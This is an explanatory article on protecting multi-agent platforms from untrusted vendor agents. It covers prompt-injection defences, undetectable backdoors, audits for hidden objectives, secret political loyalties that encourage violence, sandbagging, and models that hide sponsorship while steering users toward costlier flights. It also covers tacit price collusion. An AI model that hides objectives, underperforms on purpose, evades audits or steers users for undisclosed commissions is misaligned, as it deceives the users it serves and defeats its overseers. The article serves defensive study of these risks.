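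GPT-5.5's task completion rate was about 21 percentage points lower under multi-CaMeL, and the design prevented no attacks in this test because none had succeeded without it. A company that adopts it for such a model accepts fewer completed tasks in exchange for protection against attacks that the benchmark lacks. That may be worthwhile, since Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large competition in which adaptive attackers beat every frontier model they faced.

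Stronger models generally lose less, as the researchers conclude, but the losses still vary among the strongest. On a second benchmark, made up of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 fell from 87.5% to 79.5% and Claude Fable 5 from 88.4% to 67.9%.

A platform can require its own agents to run multi-CaMeL, but it cannot tell whether an agent on a vendor's servers keeps instructions and data apart. It should therefore label that agent's answers untrusted too.

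### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

By Costa and colleagues' classification, 20 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo need a plan that changes with what the agent reads. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the tasks lost under CaMeL to plans fixed too early. For example, if the booking agent reports that all flights to Singapore are full and suggests flying to Johor Bahru and taking a bus, an ordinary assistant can start looking for buses, but a CaMeL assistant can't unless its plan already has a branch for this case.

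A fixed plan can also continue when it should stop. In several of the industrial tasks, an agent could not find the requested data and returned data for a nearby date or a different machine instead. The orchestrator's program then continued with the wrong data. Similarly, a booking plan could accept a Wednesday flight instead of a Tuesday one.

In two newer systems, the agent reads first, and the system checks each action when the agent proposes it. In CXI, the host checks the source of every protected field, the exact effect of the action and whether the agent may perform it at that moment. In 400 coding episodes, agents completed 231 tasks safely, and no unauthorized action got through. In 73 episodes the software could not parse the model's output, in 61 the action lacked authorization, and in 35 an authorized action did not complete the task.

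The other system extends Data Flow Control, a method that restricts which database records may contribute to a result. Summers (2026) developed the method at Columbia University in *Data Flow Control*. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents by storing every tool input and output as a database record. In one task, a user wants to buy a shirt again, and the agent has to open its email for a verification code. An advertisement in the email contains an instruction to buy diet pills. A rule that the product must come from the user's order history blocks the pills and allows the shirt. After the block, the agent receives the rule it violated and the permitted sources, and tries again.

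Across four benchmarks, this cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 30–74% to 0.2–14%, while task completion rose by up to 12.7%. On AgentDyn, the benchmark with the shirt, no attack succeeded and the agent completed more tasks than it did without a defence. A model drafted each task's rules from the user's request, and people checked them. The results therefore depend on having a suitable rule for each request, which would be harder for a company to arrange than for a benchmark's designers.

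These systems weaken the objection considerably, but they still cannot handle some requests. Several banking tasks in AgentDojo ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked most of them, as intended. As with the deposit requested in a hotel's email, somebody still has to decide whether to trust whoever wrote the file.

### When everything becomes untrusted

Labels only get stricter as data is combined, so one untrusted hotel page can make a whole conversation untrusted. The ordinary agent in the FIDES experiment had this problem, and it completed 20% of the Slack tasks with checks on. The main remedy is to label each field separately and keep untrusted fields in variables, so that a trusted date stays trusted when it arrives with an untrusted comment.

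Another remedy is to pass on a label only when the data influenced the output. According to a review, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), one such method agreed with strict labelling in more than 85% of cases and marked far less data as untrusted. But it gives up the guarantee, because it has to estimate influence inside a language model, and one wrong estimate is enough for an attack to succeed.

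Labels can also fail to spread when they should. Garby found that CaMeL misses some influence through branches that do not run. Suppose a plan sets `refundable = true` and changes it to false only if the reply mentions a fee. If the reply mentions none, the second assignment never runs and the variable keeps its trusted label, although the reply determined its value. Most such systems tolerate the loss of one bit per run. But CaMeL retries failed plans, and each retry can reveal more. Multi-CaMeL does not retry, but its interpreter has the same gap.

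Finer labels also take work. Santos-Grueiro had to classify 149 fields for 24 kinds of action, and a first audit found 18 problems in the rules, including approvals granted in ordinary prose. Microsoft's integration needs a labelling function and a policy for each tool, unless the operator accepts a general default. A platform that adds a guest every week has to keep repeating this work.

### False answers in the right format

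None of these labels shows whether a value is true. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could contain an instruction to produce an empty summary, and FIDES would deliver that summary without breaking any rule. Santos-Grueiro likewise treats work quality as a separate matter. All 40 tasks in an audit passed the security check, but 11 needed further review for problems such as missing tests or outdated information. If the booking agent offers a $700 flight for $1,140, the price is a valid number below the limit, and the employee may well confirm it.

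Data Flow Control can catch some of these errors by requiring a value to come from a particular record. In Summers's example, an agent preparing a tax return may enter an expense only if it derives from a real receipt. The rule runs inside the database query and adds almost nothing to its running time. DAPLab, the research group behind the system, reports a query that took 100.11 milliseconds instead of 100. The group also tried having two frontier models do the checking instead, giving them a single tax rule and ten queries, five of which broke it. The models were right at most half the time, no better than guessing.

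The database version checks each query separately, and *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), an earlier paper on the method, warns that a series of permitted queries can together break a policy. For the trip, the booking agent could choose the flight while the company takes the price from the airline's records, so that the agent could not inflate the fare.

This works only where the company has a second source, and the company has none for the agent's judgement of which flight best suits the traveller. A commission could have shaped that judgement even if every field and label is correct.

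## What can an orchestrator verify about a guest's objectives?

The company can observe a booking agent's replies in particular situations, but not whether the agent is trying to earn commissions or to advise impartially. That objective also affects what the agent would do in situations that have never come up. Suppose two booking agents recommend the same hotel in every test. The hotel suits the traveller each time, but only one agent picks it for that reason. The other picks it because the hotel's owner pays the agent's vendor. The tests would distinguish the two agents only if they included a trip for which that hotel was a poor choice.

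A hidden objective is an aim that an agent pursues in some situations without disclosing it. A reviewer may find one that is written in the agent's instructions, but not one that training has put into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

### What the proofs rule out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none does. For example, no checker can always tell whether a booking program will ever recommend a certain hotel. For any program P, someone could write a booking program that first runs P and recommends the hotel only if P finishes. The checker's answer would then reveal whether P finishes, and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

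Rice's theorem concerns procedures that have to work for all programs, so it doesn't stop a reviewer from verifying a particular one, for example by proving that the payment object never pays more than its limit. A language model with a fixed maximum length of input and output falls outside the theorem, because an auditor could in principle try every input. In practice there are too many to try, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 inputs of 1,000 tokens.

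A second limit does apply to particular models. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts loan applications into approvals and rejections. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change a few minor digits in any application so that the classifier approves it. Whether the bank can detect this depends on its access:

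- If the bank can only send queries, the company can hide a backdoor in any classifier by using digital signatures. The altered classifier treats part of each application as a signature on the rest and changes its answer only when the signature is valid. To find even one application on which the altered and original classifiers differ, the bank would have to forge a signature.
- If the bank has the weights and the training data, the proof covers two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. To tell the result from a clean model, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

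The second guarantee is stronger because an auditor who holds the weights can also run every query, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains. Both guarantees concern classifiers and rest on standard but unproven assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a clean result from an efficient test cannot, in general, rule out a backdoor, but they did not prove that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable to an auditor with the weights.

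*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the threat from attackers who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. Training a model to recognise a trigger from such examples is itself a method for learning the trigger, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover it. The attacker therefore cannot install a trigger that is too hard for such a defender to learn. But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and a company that has never seen its booking agent misbehave has none. The result also does not cover a malicious vendor that trains its own model and can write a backdoor directly into the weights.

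### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Suppose the company sends the booking agent 3,000 test trips and finds nothing wrong with any of the replies. If the agent fails at a true rate of *p*, the chance of 3,000 clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^3000. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the results at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

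If a guest agent shows no failures in testing, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 3 divided by the number of trials. After 3,000 clean trials, that bound is 0.1%, so a platform that handles 10,000 bookings a day could still have about ten bad ones daily.

The same test provides very little evidence about rare triggers. If the agent misbehaves only in response to something that appears in one trip in a million, the chance that 3,000 trips include it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3000, or about 0.3%.

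| Clean trials | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Chance of including a one-in-a-million trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 26% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 95% |

These figures assume independent trials drawn from the same mix of situations as real use. If the company wrote 30 trips and made 100 small variations of each, and the agent treats all variations of a trip alike, the company has effectively run only 30 trials, and the bound is about 9.5%. If the test accounts never contain a real credit card, the tests can't detect an agent that waits for one before misbehaving, however many the company runs.

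A malicious vendor can also decide when the trigger appears. A phrase that appears by chance in one trip in a million can appear in every trip to Singapore if a hotel there adds it to its web page. The trigger's rate in ordinary traffic therefore does not limit its rate during an attack.

### The auditing game of 2025

Auditors can do better than random trials by deliberately searching for an objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested this by training a model with a secret objective and asking four teams to find it without knowing what it was.

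The model's objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 such flaws, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit the flaws and conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

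Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and withheld five of the flaws from the later training. The model had been trained on text about these five but never rewarded for exploiting them, and it exploited them anyway. This generalisation is better evidence of an objective than any number of repetitions of a trained habit.

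The replication was also harder to audit. Marks and colleagues had extracted some information from their model by making it write the user's next message, which worked in 1.2% of samples, or continue a description of the assistant in the third person, which worked in 11.4%. Both methods failed almost completely on the rebuilt model after the concealment training. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features people can try to interpret, did find one feature that became active whenever the model exploited a flaw. No team played the game again, so nobody knows whether auditors would have understood what the feature meant.

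### Petri and automated audits

Human teams are expensive, and a team that has learned the answer cannot play again. Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025, automates much of the work with three models. An auditor model invents a scenario and simulates the user and the tools, a target model responds, and a judge model scores the conversation for worrying behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the results would not depend on an AI developer.

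Petri works best on a model that does not hide what it is doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three sabotaged Anthropic's work but were not trained to conceal anything, and two were harmless. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations per audit, and a researcher with two hours to study the results classified all five models correctly. Without the researcher, the automated reports exposed only one saboteur. Petri had recorded incriminating conversations with the other two, but the reports averaged them with thousands of others, many of them mildly odd. A platform that reads only the summary score could miss incriminating conversations that the audit has already recorded.

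The score also depends on how the operator sets up the audit. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to measure how often coding agents cheat on impossible tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. When they gave the auditor records of the target's performance on a related benchmark, the score rose in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of this increase remained when the auditor received only the abstract of the benchmark's paper. When they gave the auditor a sample codebase instead, the score in one pairing fell from 4.8 to 1.3. A vendor can therefore report a low Petri score without having a safer agent, so a platform should also ask for the audit settings.

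A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports that giving Petri's auditor real instructions, tools and code raised a measure of how closely its audits resemble real use from 4.6% to 32.8%.

### A loyalty that the audits missed

The most relevant test for a platform with guests involves models that secretly serve someone. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three Qwen-2.5 models (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence. They were meant to behave like ordinary assistants in all other conversations.

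The training set had 60,237 synthetic conversations of three kinds. In the first, an extreme user supported the target politician, and the model encouraged the user. The model refused in the other two kinds, where the user either supported that politician but was not extreme, or was extreme but supported someone else. In new conversations of the first kind, the loyalty appeared 70.0% of the time in the smallest model, 69.5% in the middle one and 70.0% in the largest. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without an extreme user and at most 1% of those about another politician. A 7B model trained without the refusals was much less selective, showing the loyalty in 22% and 19% of these conversations, respectively.

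Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only queries. They tried five static methods, meaning prepared prompts that did not adapt to the replies:

- asking the model directly whom it serves
- writing the first words of an incriminating answer for it to continue
- doing the same in what looks like a private notepad
- removing the chat format and having it complete a sentence about the assistant's loyalty
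- letting it write both sides of a conversation

They ran each method 30 times per model at each of five levels of prior knowledge. At the last level, they told the auditor both the politician's name and the activating condition. They also ran 20 Petri audits per model at each level.

| What the auditor knew | Loyalty found by the static methods | Petri audits |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Near the untrained models |
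| Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | Near the untrained models |
| What activates this loyalty | 0% | Near the untrained models |
| Whom the model serves, but not what activates the loyalty | 0–17%, depending on method and model | Near the untrained models |
| Both | Left out of the main comparison | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% of audits |

At the first three levels, the static methods produced 1,350 replies from the three models and no confirmed detections. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, about 5% of replies revealed the loyalty. Even the last row is ambiguous, because the untrained 1.5B model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits, so the extreme prompts alone could produce them. To confirm the loyalty, Lamerton and Roger repeated the audit of the 7B model with four other politicians, and the one it was trained to be loyal to stood out on three of Petri's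 four scores.

An auditor without a suspect could repeat such comparisons for every candidate, but with 100 possible beneficiaries, 100 possible activating conditions and 20 audits for each pair, the search would take 200,000 audits. The possible beneficiaries are easier to list for a booking agent, since the parties who would pay for its recommendations are mostly hotels, airlines and booking sites.

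Checks of the training data did better. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7B models on datasets in which the poisoned conversations made up only 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5 to 64.5% of matching conversations. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each dataset were, without telling it about loyalties or politicians. In the 12.5% dataset, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned, compared with three of five in the 6.25% dataset and one of three in the 3.125% dataset.

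A random sample of 100 conversations from each dataset would contain about twelve, six and three poisoned ones, respectively, so the monitor probably gave its highest rating to fewer than half of them. But an investigator needs only one clear example to start looking further, and the monitor found at least one in each dataset without knowing whom the model served. The poisoned conversations were conspicuous because they encouraged violence. A monitor would have much less to notice in training examples where an assistant recommends a pleasant hotel from a particular chain. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers may be able to pass on a loyalty through data that looks harmless.

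The results may overstate or understate what a real vendor could hide. The loyalty was fragile, and it appeared less often in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own, which made it harder to detect but also less useful to an attacker. A simpler backdoor took much less effort to train. After fewer than 900 training examples, a 7B model praised the politician every time it was given one fixed sentence.

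### Does looking inside the model help?

Lamerton and Roger used no information from inside the models, and they suggest that auditors with access to it might succeed. Other studies have tested this on different models, with mixed results.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An investigator agent questioned each model with various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of investigations succeeded. Adding summaries of Petri audits lowered this to 30.9%, partly because the agent followed Petri's leads and neglected its own. With the best tool, another model wrote many varied openings for the target model to complete as plain text. This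 raised success to 58.0% and needed no access to the target's weights.

Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity raised the average success rate on the easier targets from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Every model in AuditBench had something to find and the investigator knew this, so the benchmark does not measure how often such an audit would accuse an honest vendor.

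In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately performed badly on tests of their abilities. The other three were harmless but had distracting quirks. After 160 hours of querying the models and measuring their internals, the auditors had classified one correctly. False accusations were the main problem, as the auditors had flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the underperforming ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than tossing a coin.

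Removing the behaviour was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was a poor way to detect the behaviour. A platform that holds a guest's weights could use such training without first deciding whether the guest is underperforming on purpose. However, the method needs tasks with known correct answers, which don't exist for choices such as which hotel suits a traveller best.

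Another approach is to audit a copy of the model that is worse at hiding its behaviour. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) used 14 AuditBench models, each with a hidden behaviour, and trained a student model to imitate each one's answers to everyday questions. Under the most direct questioning, the originals disclosed their hidden behaviour in 22% of replies on average and the students in 65%. The students apparently learned the behaviour faster than they learned to hide it. The 65% figure is the highest reached at any point in training, but for 12 of the 14 behaviours, students of a harmless model almost never produced a matching disclosure.

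The method worked well only when the student started from the same base model as the original. Most of the gain disappeared when the student was a smaller Llama model, and the method was also much weaker on originals with stronger concealment training. The main experiments used the probabilities that the original assigned to possible next words, which a vendor's remote agent would not normally reveal. Training on only the text of the replies also worked, but less well.

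*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer success. The study planted three objectives in each of two models, including the promotion of a fictional dessert brand, and compared the models' internal activity with that of a set of reference models. It found features that were 5 to 22 times as active when a model pursued a planted objective as in matched conversations, and suppressing these features removed the behaviour completely. However, the method analysed conversations in which the objective was already visible. It could help a company that has a booking agent's weights understand why the agent has started to behave strangely, but it has not been shown to find an objective that has never appeared in an agent's behaviour.

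### What each level of access supports

| Access | What the platform can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from real tasks only | Whether results it can check elsewhere, such as fares, are correct, and how often they are wrong | The reasons for a choice, and behaviour in other kinds of task |
| Unlimited queries | A failure rate for any situation it can imitate, and some evidence for or against a specific suspicion | Rare or secret triggers, some of which no efficient test can find, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved for classifiers |
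| Weights | Internal signs of a suspected aim, and sometimes a way to train unwanted behaviour out | Well-concealed aims, and proof that no aim is hidden |
| Training data | Suspicious examples, even without knowing whom the agent serves | Examples that look harmless, and data the vendor withheld |
| The developer's records | What the developer intended, from instructions, commission contracts and earlier test results | False or missing records, and aims that arose in training by accident |

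A company that uses a vendor's remote booking agent usually has the first kind of access. It can buy some of the second, although a dishonest vendor may treat test traffic differently from real traffic. The other kinds require the vendor's cooperation, possibly through an outside auditor who keeps the material confidential. Attestation can then confirm that the running agent is the one the auditor examined.

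For a guest that earns commissions, the developer's records may be the most revealing source, since a payment contract is direct evidence of an incentive that even a thousand hotel rankings show only indirectly. The records' value depends on who could have changed them. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose four grades of evidence. From lowest to highest, these are the agent's own account, logs that the vendor controls, records whose fingerprints an outside witness holds so that later changes can be detected, and records produced inside attested hardware.

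A genuine record can still mislead if it covers only part of what happened. For example, a vendor could supply a complete, attested log of every hotel search that leaves out commission payments because they run through a separate accounting system. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to come with a statement of what it includes and leaves out. They also warn against using an auditor built on the same model as the agent it examines, because the two are likely to miss the same things. The company assistant would therefore be a poor judge of a booking agent if both ran on the same model.

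### Better audits or tighter limits?

One response to these results is to improve audits. The field is young, and Sheshadri and colleagues raised the success rate by more than 20 percentage points by giving the investigator a better way to use an existing technique. Automated benchmarks let researchers test many such improvements, which was not possible in games with human auditors. Many hidden aims will also be easier to find than the planted ones because nobody has trained the agent to conceal them. For example, a vendor's training might accidentally teach its agent to prefer expensive hotels. Even an imperfect audit may deter a vendor that has a reputation to lose.

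This argument is weaker against a vendor that intends to deceive. The vendor can also use public auditing tools and train its agent until they find nothing, much as AuditBench did to create harder targets. The vendor also knows in advance the one situation in which the agent misbehaves, which an auditor has to find.

The other response is to check outcomes and limit harm without relying on knowledge of the guest's aim. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to assume it may contain a backdoor, and they call for defences that work without detecting it. The model-level defences they examined all have gaps. Extra training doesn't remove their signature-based backdoor. Adding random noise to the inputs can disrupt a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes them. Proof that the vendor ran an agreed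 training method correctly helps a client who is renting computers, but it is much less useful to one who is paying for the vendor's expertise.

Because a platform controls what happens outside the model, it can also set limits that don't depend on a successful audit. The payment object caps a payment at $1,200 and fixes the payee whether the booking agent is honest, poisoned or malicious, and a guest that never receives the passport number cannot leak it.

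They do depend on the platform being able to recognise a bad outcome, or at least to keep the worst one tolerable. The company can compare a fare with the airline's own price before it pays, but it cannot easily tell that a hotel was the second-best choice. An agent that wastes $20 on each of 10,000 trips costs the company $200,000 without exceeding any limit. If an agent leaks a secret, such as a planned acquisition, checking afterwards cannot undo the leak.

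The disagreement is therefore mostly about which tasks a platform wants to delegate. For payments, bookings and other actions with results that software can check, limits are the better choice, because the evidence that audits work is weakest for the vendors that limits are meant to stop. For advice, rankings and drafts, much of the possible harm can still occur within the limits, so the platform has to combine audits with a second opinion, or leave the judgement to an agent or a person it has better reason to trust.

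## What goes wrong when a guest serves someone besides the user?

Suppose the booking agent finds two flights to Singapore, one for $820 and one for $1,140. Both are within the $1,200 limit, and the company has approved both airlines. The airline selling the $1,140 flight pays the agent's vendor a 5% commission, while the other pays nothing. The agent recommends the $1,140 flight, and the employee accepts. If the flights are otherwise equal, the company spends an extra $320 so that the vendor can earn $57.

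The payment object allows this purchase, and the agent has said nothing false. Requiring the agent to always choose the cheapest flight would prevent the purchase but would also block good advice. On some trips, only the more expensive flight arrives in time for the opening session. If arriving on time is worth $400 to the company, the more expensive flight is the better choice by $80.

Suppose this happens on 30% of trips. An honest agent recommends the more expensive flight only on those trips. A biased agent also recommends it on half of the other trips, for a total of 65%. The bias costs the company an average of $112 per trip and earns the vendor about $20, yet an honest agent could have made any one of these recommendations.

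### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists call this a principal–agent problem. An agent acts on behalf of a principal, which is a person or organisation, and the problem arises when their interests differ and the principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the idea to systems of language models. The booking agent has hidden information, such as the commission and any flights it left out of its reply, and can take hidden actions, such as searching only the airlines that pay.

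*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) sets out the hidden-action model that Bengt Holmström published in 1979. The principal sees only an outcome, which depends partly on chance, so she bases payment on it. The agent then takes the action that pays it most after its own costs. An outcome can make one action more likely than another without proving which one the agent took. In the example, a single recommendation of the more expensive flight is evidence for the biased agent over the honest one by only about two to one.

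The company could pay the vendor a share of any savings below the $1,200 limit. To outweigh the commission, the share *s* must satisfy 380*s* ≥ 60*s* + 57, so it must be at least about 17.8%. The table uses 20%.

| | $820 flight | $1,140 flight |
|---|---|---|
| Commission from the airline | $0 | $57 |
| Share of savings from the company | $76 | $12 |
| Vendor's total | $76 | $69 |
| Company's total cost | $896 | $1,152 |

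The vendor now does better by recommending the cheaper flight, even on trips where the traveller needs the more expensive one. The company also has to know the commission, because if the airline secretly doubles it, the share has to be at least 35.6%.

Holmström also showed that an extra signal can improve a contract if it reveals something about the agent's action that the outcome does not. A second quote could be such a signal.

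The vendor may also save money by having its agent do less work. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models an agent that privately chooses which language model to use and how many tokens to spend, and warns that charging by the token gives the agent different aims from the customer's. A flat fee makes it harder to hide messages in a bill, but it lets the vendor keep whatever it saves by searching less.

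### How readily models follow a commission

A vendor may be able to steer travellers with just a line in its agent's instructions, without secretly training a loyalty into the model. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models a choice between two flights. The instructions suggested, but did not require, giving priority to a sponsoring airline whose flight cost almost twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Newer models may behave differently, but the spread suggests that the vendor's choice of model matters a lot.

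In another test, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. When models brought up a sponsored flight anyway, they concealed the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. The researchers detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so fact-checking those details would not have caught the concealment.

They also varied the commission rate and the user's wealth, and fitted this formula to each model's choices:

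P(sponsored flight) = σ(α + β(*c*₀ − *c*₁)/*w* + γ*rc*₁)

Here *c*₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, *c*₀ the price of the other, *w* the user's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The function σ turns the sum into a probability. A model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor is α, while β and γ measure how strongly it responds to the user's cost and the company's commission. Most models had a high α and responded more consistently to the user's cost than to the commission. A small commission might therefore steer an agent almost as much as a large one, although models that nearly always recommended the sponsor had little room to respond to a larger commission.

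Instructions to serve only the customer helped with most models. But even then, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

Agents can steer users even without a commission. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) reports that personal agents recommend more expensive options to users they infer are wealthy, even when those users ask them not to. The study compares the recommended prices and makes no claim about the agents' motives. In the flight experiment, models recommended the sponsored option 64.1% of the time to users who appeared privileged and 48.6% of the time to those who appeared disadvantaged. These results are a reason for the company assistant to leave the traveller's job title out of its request.

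Customers may not notice when a guest steers them toward sponsored products. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose e-books, a fifth of which were sponsored. Shoppers chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time through a language model and 22.4% through ordinary search, and most did not detect the steering.

TourMart measures steering by travel agents. A simulated traveller considers the same trip twice, once with a message from a model told about the commission and once with a plain list of facts. Across 143 pairs, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points with one model as the traveller and 3.5 with another. Liu chose borderline offers, so the effect across all bookings would probably be smaller. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the commission from that of persuasive writing in general.

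### Whom the published rules put first

The developers of the leading models publish rules for such conflicts. OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the five values behind the document, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the ranking, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares this version with the previous one and finds them similar in philosophy and practice.

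Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has a similar order under different names. It lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users. The chapter *Understanding Principals* gives Anthropic the highest authority and calls for different treatment and trust for each kind. Claude is to trust an operator roughly as an employee trusts a manager. Other agents that merely appear in a conversation are not principals, and neither are documents or tool outputs.

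Both companies therefore let the business that deploys a model direct it in ways the user cannot override, but both also protect the user. Under the constitution, operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says the company intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. That commitment concerns OpenAI's own aims, and it is less clear how far it limits a travel company that builds on its model. It is also debatable whether recommending a permitted flight that costs $320 more counts as turning a model against its user. Hiding the commission is harder to defend, since both documents call for honesty.

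Neither ranking has an obvious place for a second business. Suppose the platform's policy is to list the cheapest suitable fare first, while the vendor's instructions put partner airlines first. In the booking agent's conversation, the vendor is the operator, and the assistant's message relaying the platform's policy has at most a user's authority. In the assistant's conversation, the platform is the operator, and the booking agent's reply is only information. Both models could follow their developers' rules, and the reply would still list partner airlines first.

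If the agent runs in the platform's sandbox, the platform could add its policy to the agent's instructions. The agent would then have two operators, and their contract would have to settle whose instructions prevail. The published rules do not bind an agent built on another developer's model. They also describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version from October, acknowledged that the company's production models did not yet fully match that behaviour.

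### When every agent is acceptable but the result is not

A platform can also get a bad result from agents that would each pass inspection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

One danger is that an orchestrator can split a harmful task into requests that look harmless on their own. Suppose a dishonest employee asks for a list of a rival's staff who will attend the Singapore conference, a polite email about a changed flight, and a login page in the airline's colours. Three guests could each handle one request as ordinary travel or design work, but together the results could be used to steal passwords. Only the orchestrator handles all three requests, so the platform has to check their combined purpose there. The check fails if the employee spreads the requests over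 several sessions or platforms.

Agents can also keep prices high without exchanging messages. Suppose two vendors' pricing agents compete for 1,000 bookings a week, and each booking costs the vendor $8 to handle. If both charge $20, they split the bookings and each earns $6,000 a week. An agent that cuts its fee to $18 wins every booking and earns $10,000 for one week. If its rival responds and both fees fall to $12, each earns $2,000 a week. The agent that cut its fee has gained $4,000 once and loses $4,000 in every later week, so an agent that maximises long-run profit may learn not to cut its fee. Hammond and colleagues include a case study of German petrol stations, where Stephanie Assad and other economists found that profit margins in places with two competing stations rose when both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

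Shared mistakes are a third problem. If three agents each misjudge 10% of trips independently, a majority of them is wrong on 2.8%. If they run on the same model and misjudge the same trips, the majority is wrong on 10%. If all three share half of their errors, the majority is wrong on 5.8%, so adding the second and third agents helps much less than it seems to.

Agents may also neglect checks that mainly help others. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) studies this with a game in which an agent pays for each question it asks, but the answers mostly benefit the next agent. Similarly, when a booking agent confirms the arrival time with the airline, the benefit goes to the agent that books the airport transfer.

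Even loyal agents can make a market work badly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, largely from Microsoft, 2025) simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. The customers' agents searched for a restaurant or contractor, exchanged messages, received offers and paid. A customer's benefit was the value of a suitable purchase minus its price, and an unsuitable purchase had no value.

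The strongest models came close to the best possible result when the search returned the three best matches. They did worse with a realistic search, and worse still when it returned more results. Raising the number of results from three to 100 lowered customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few of the businesses they found.

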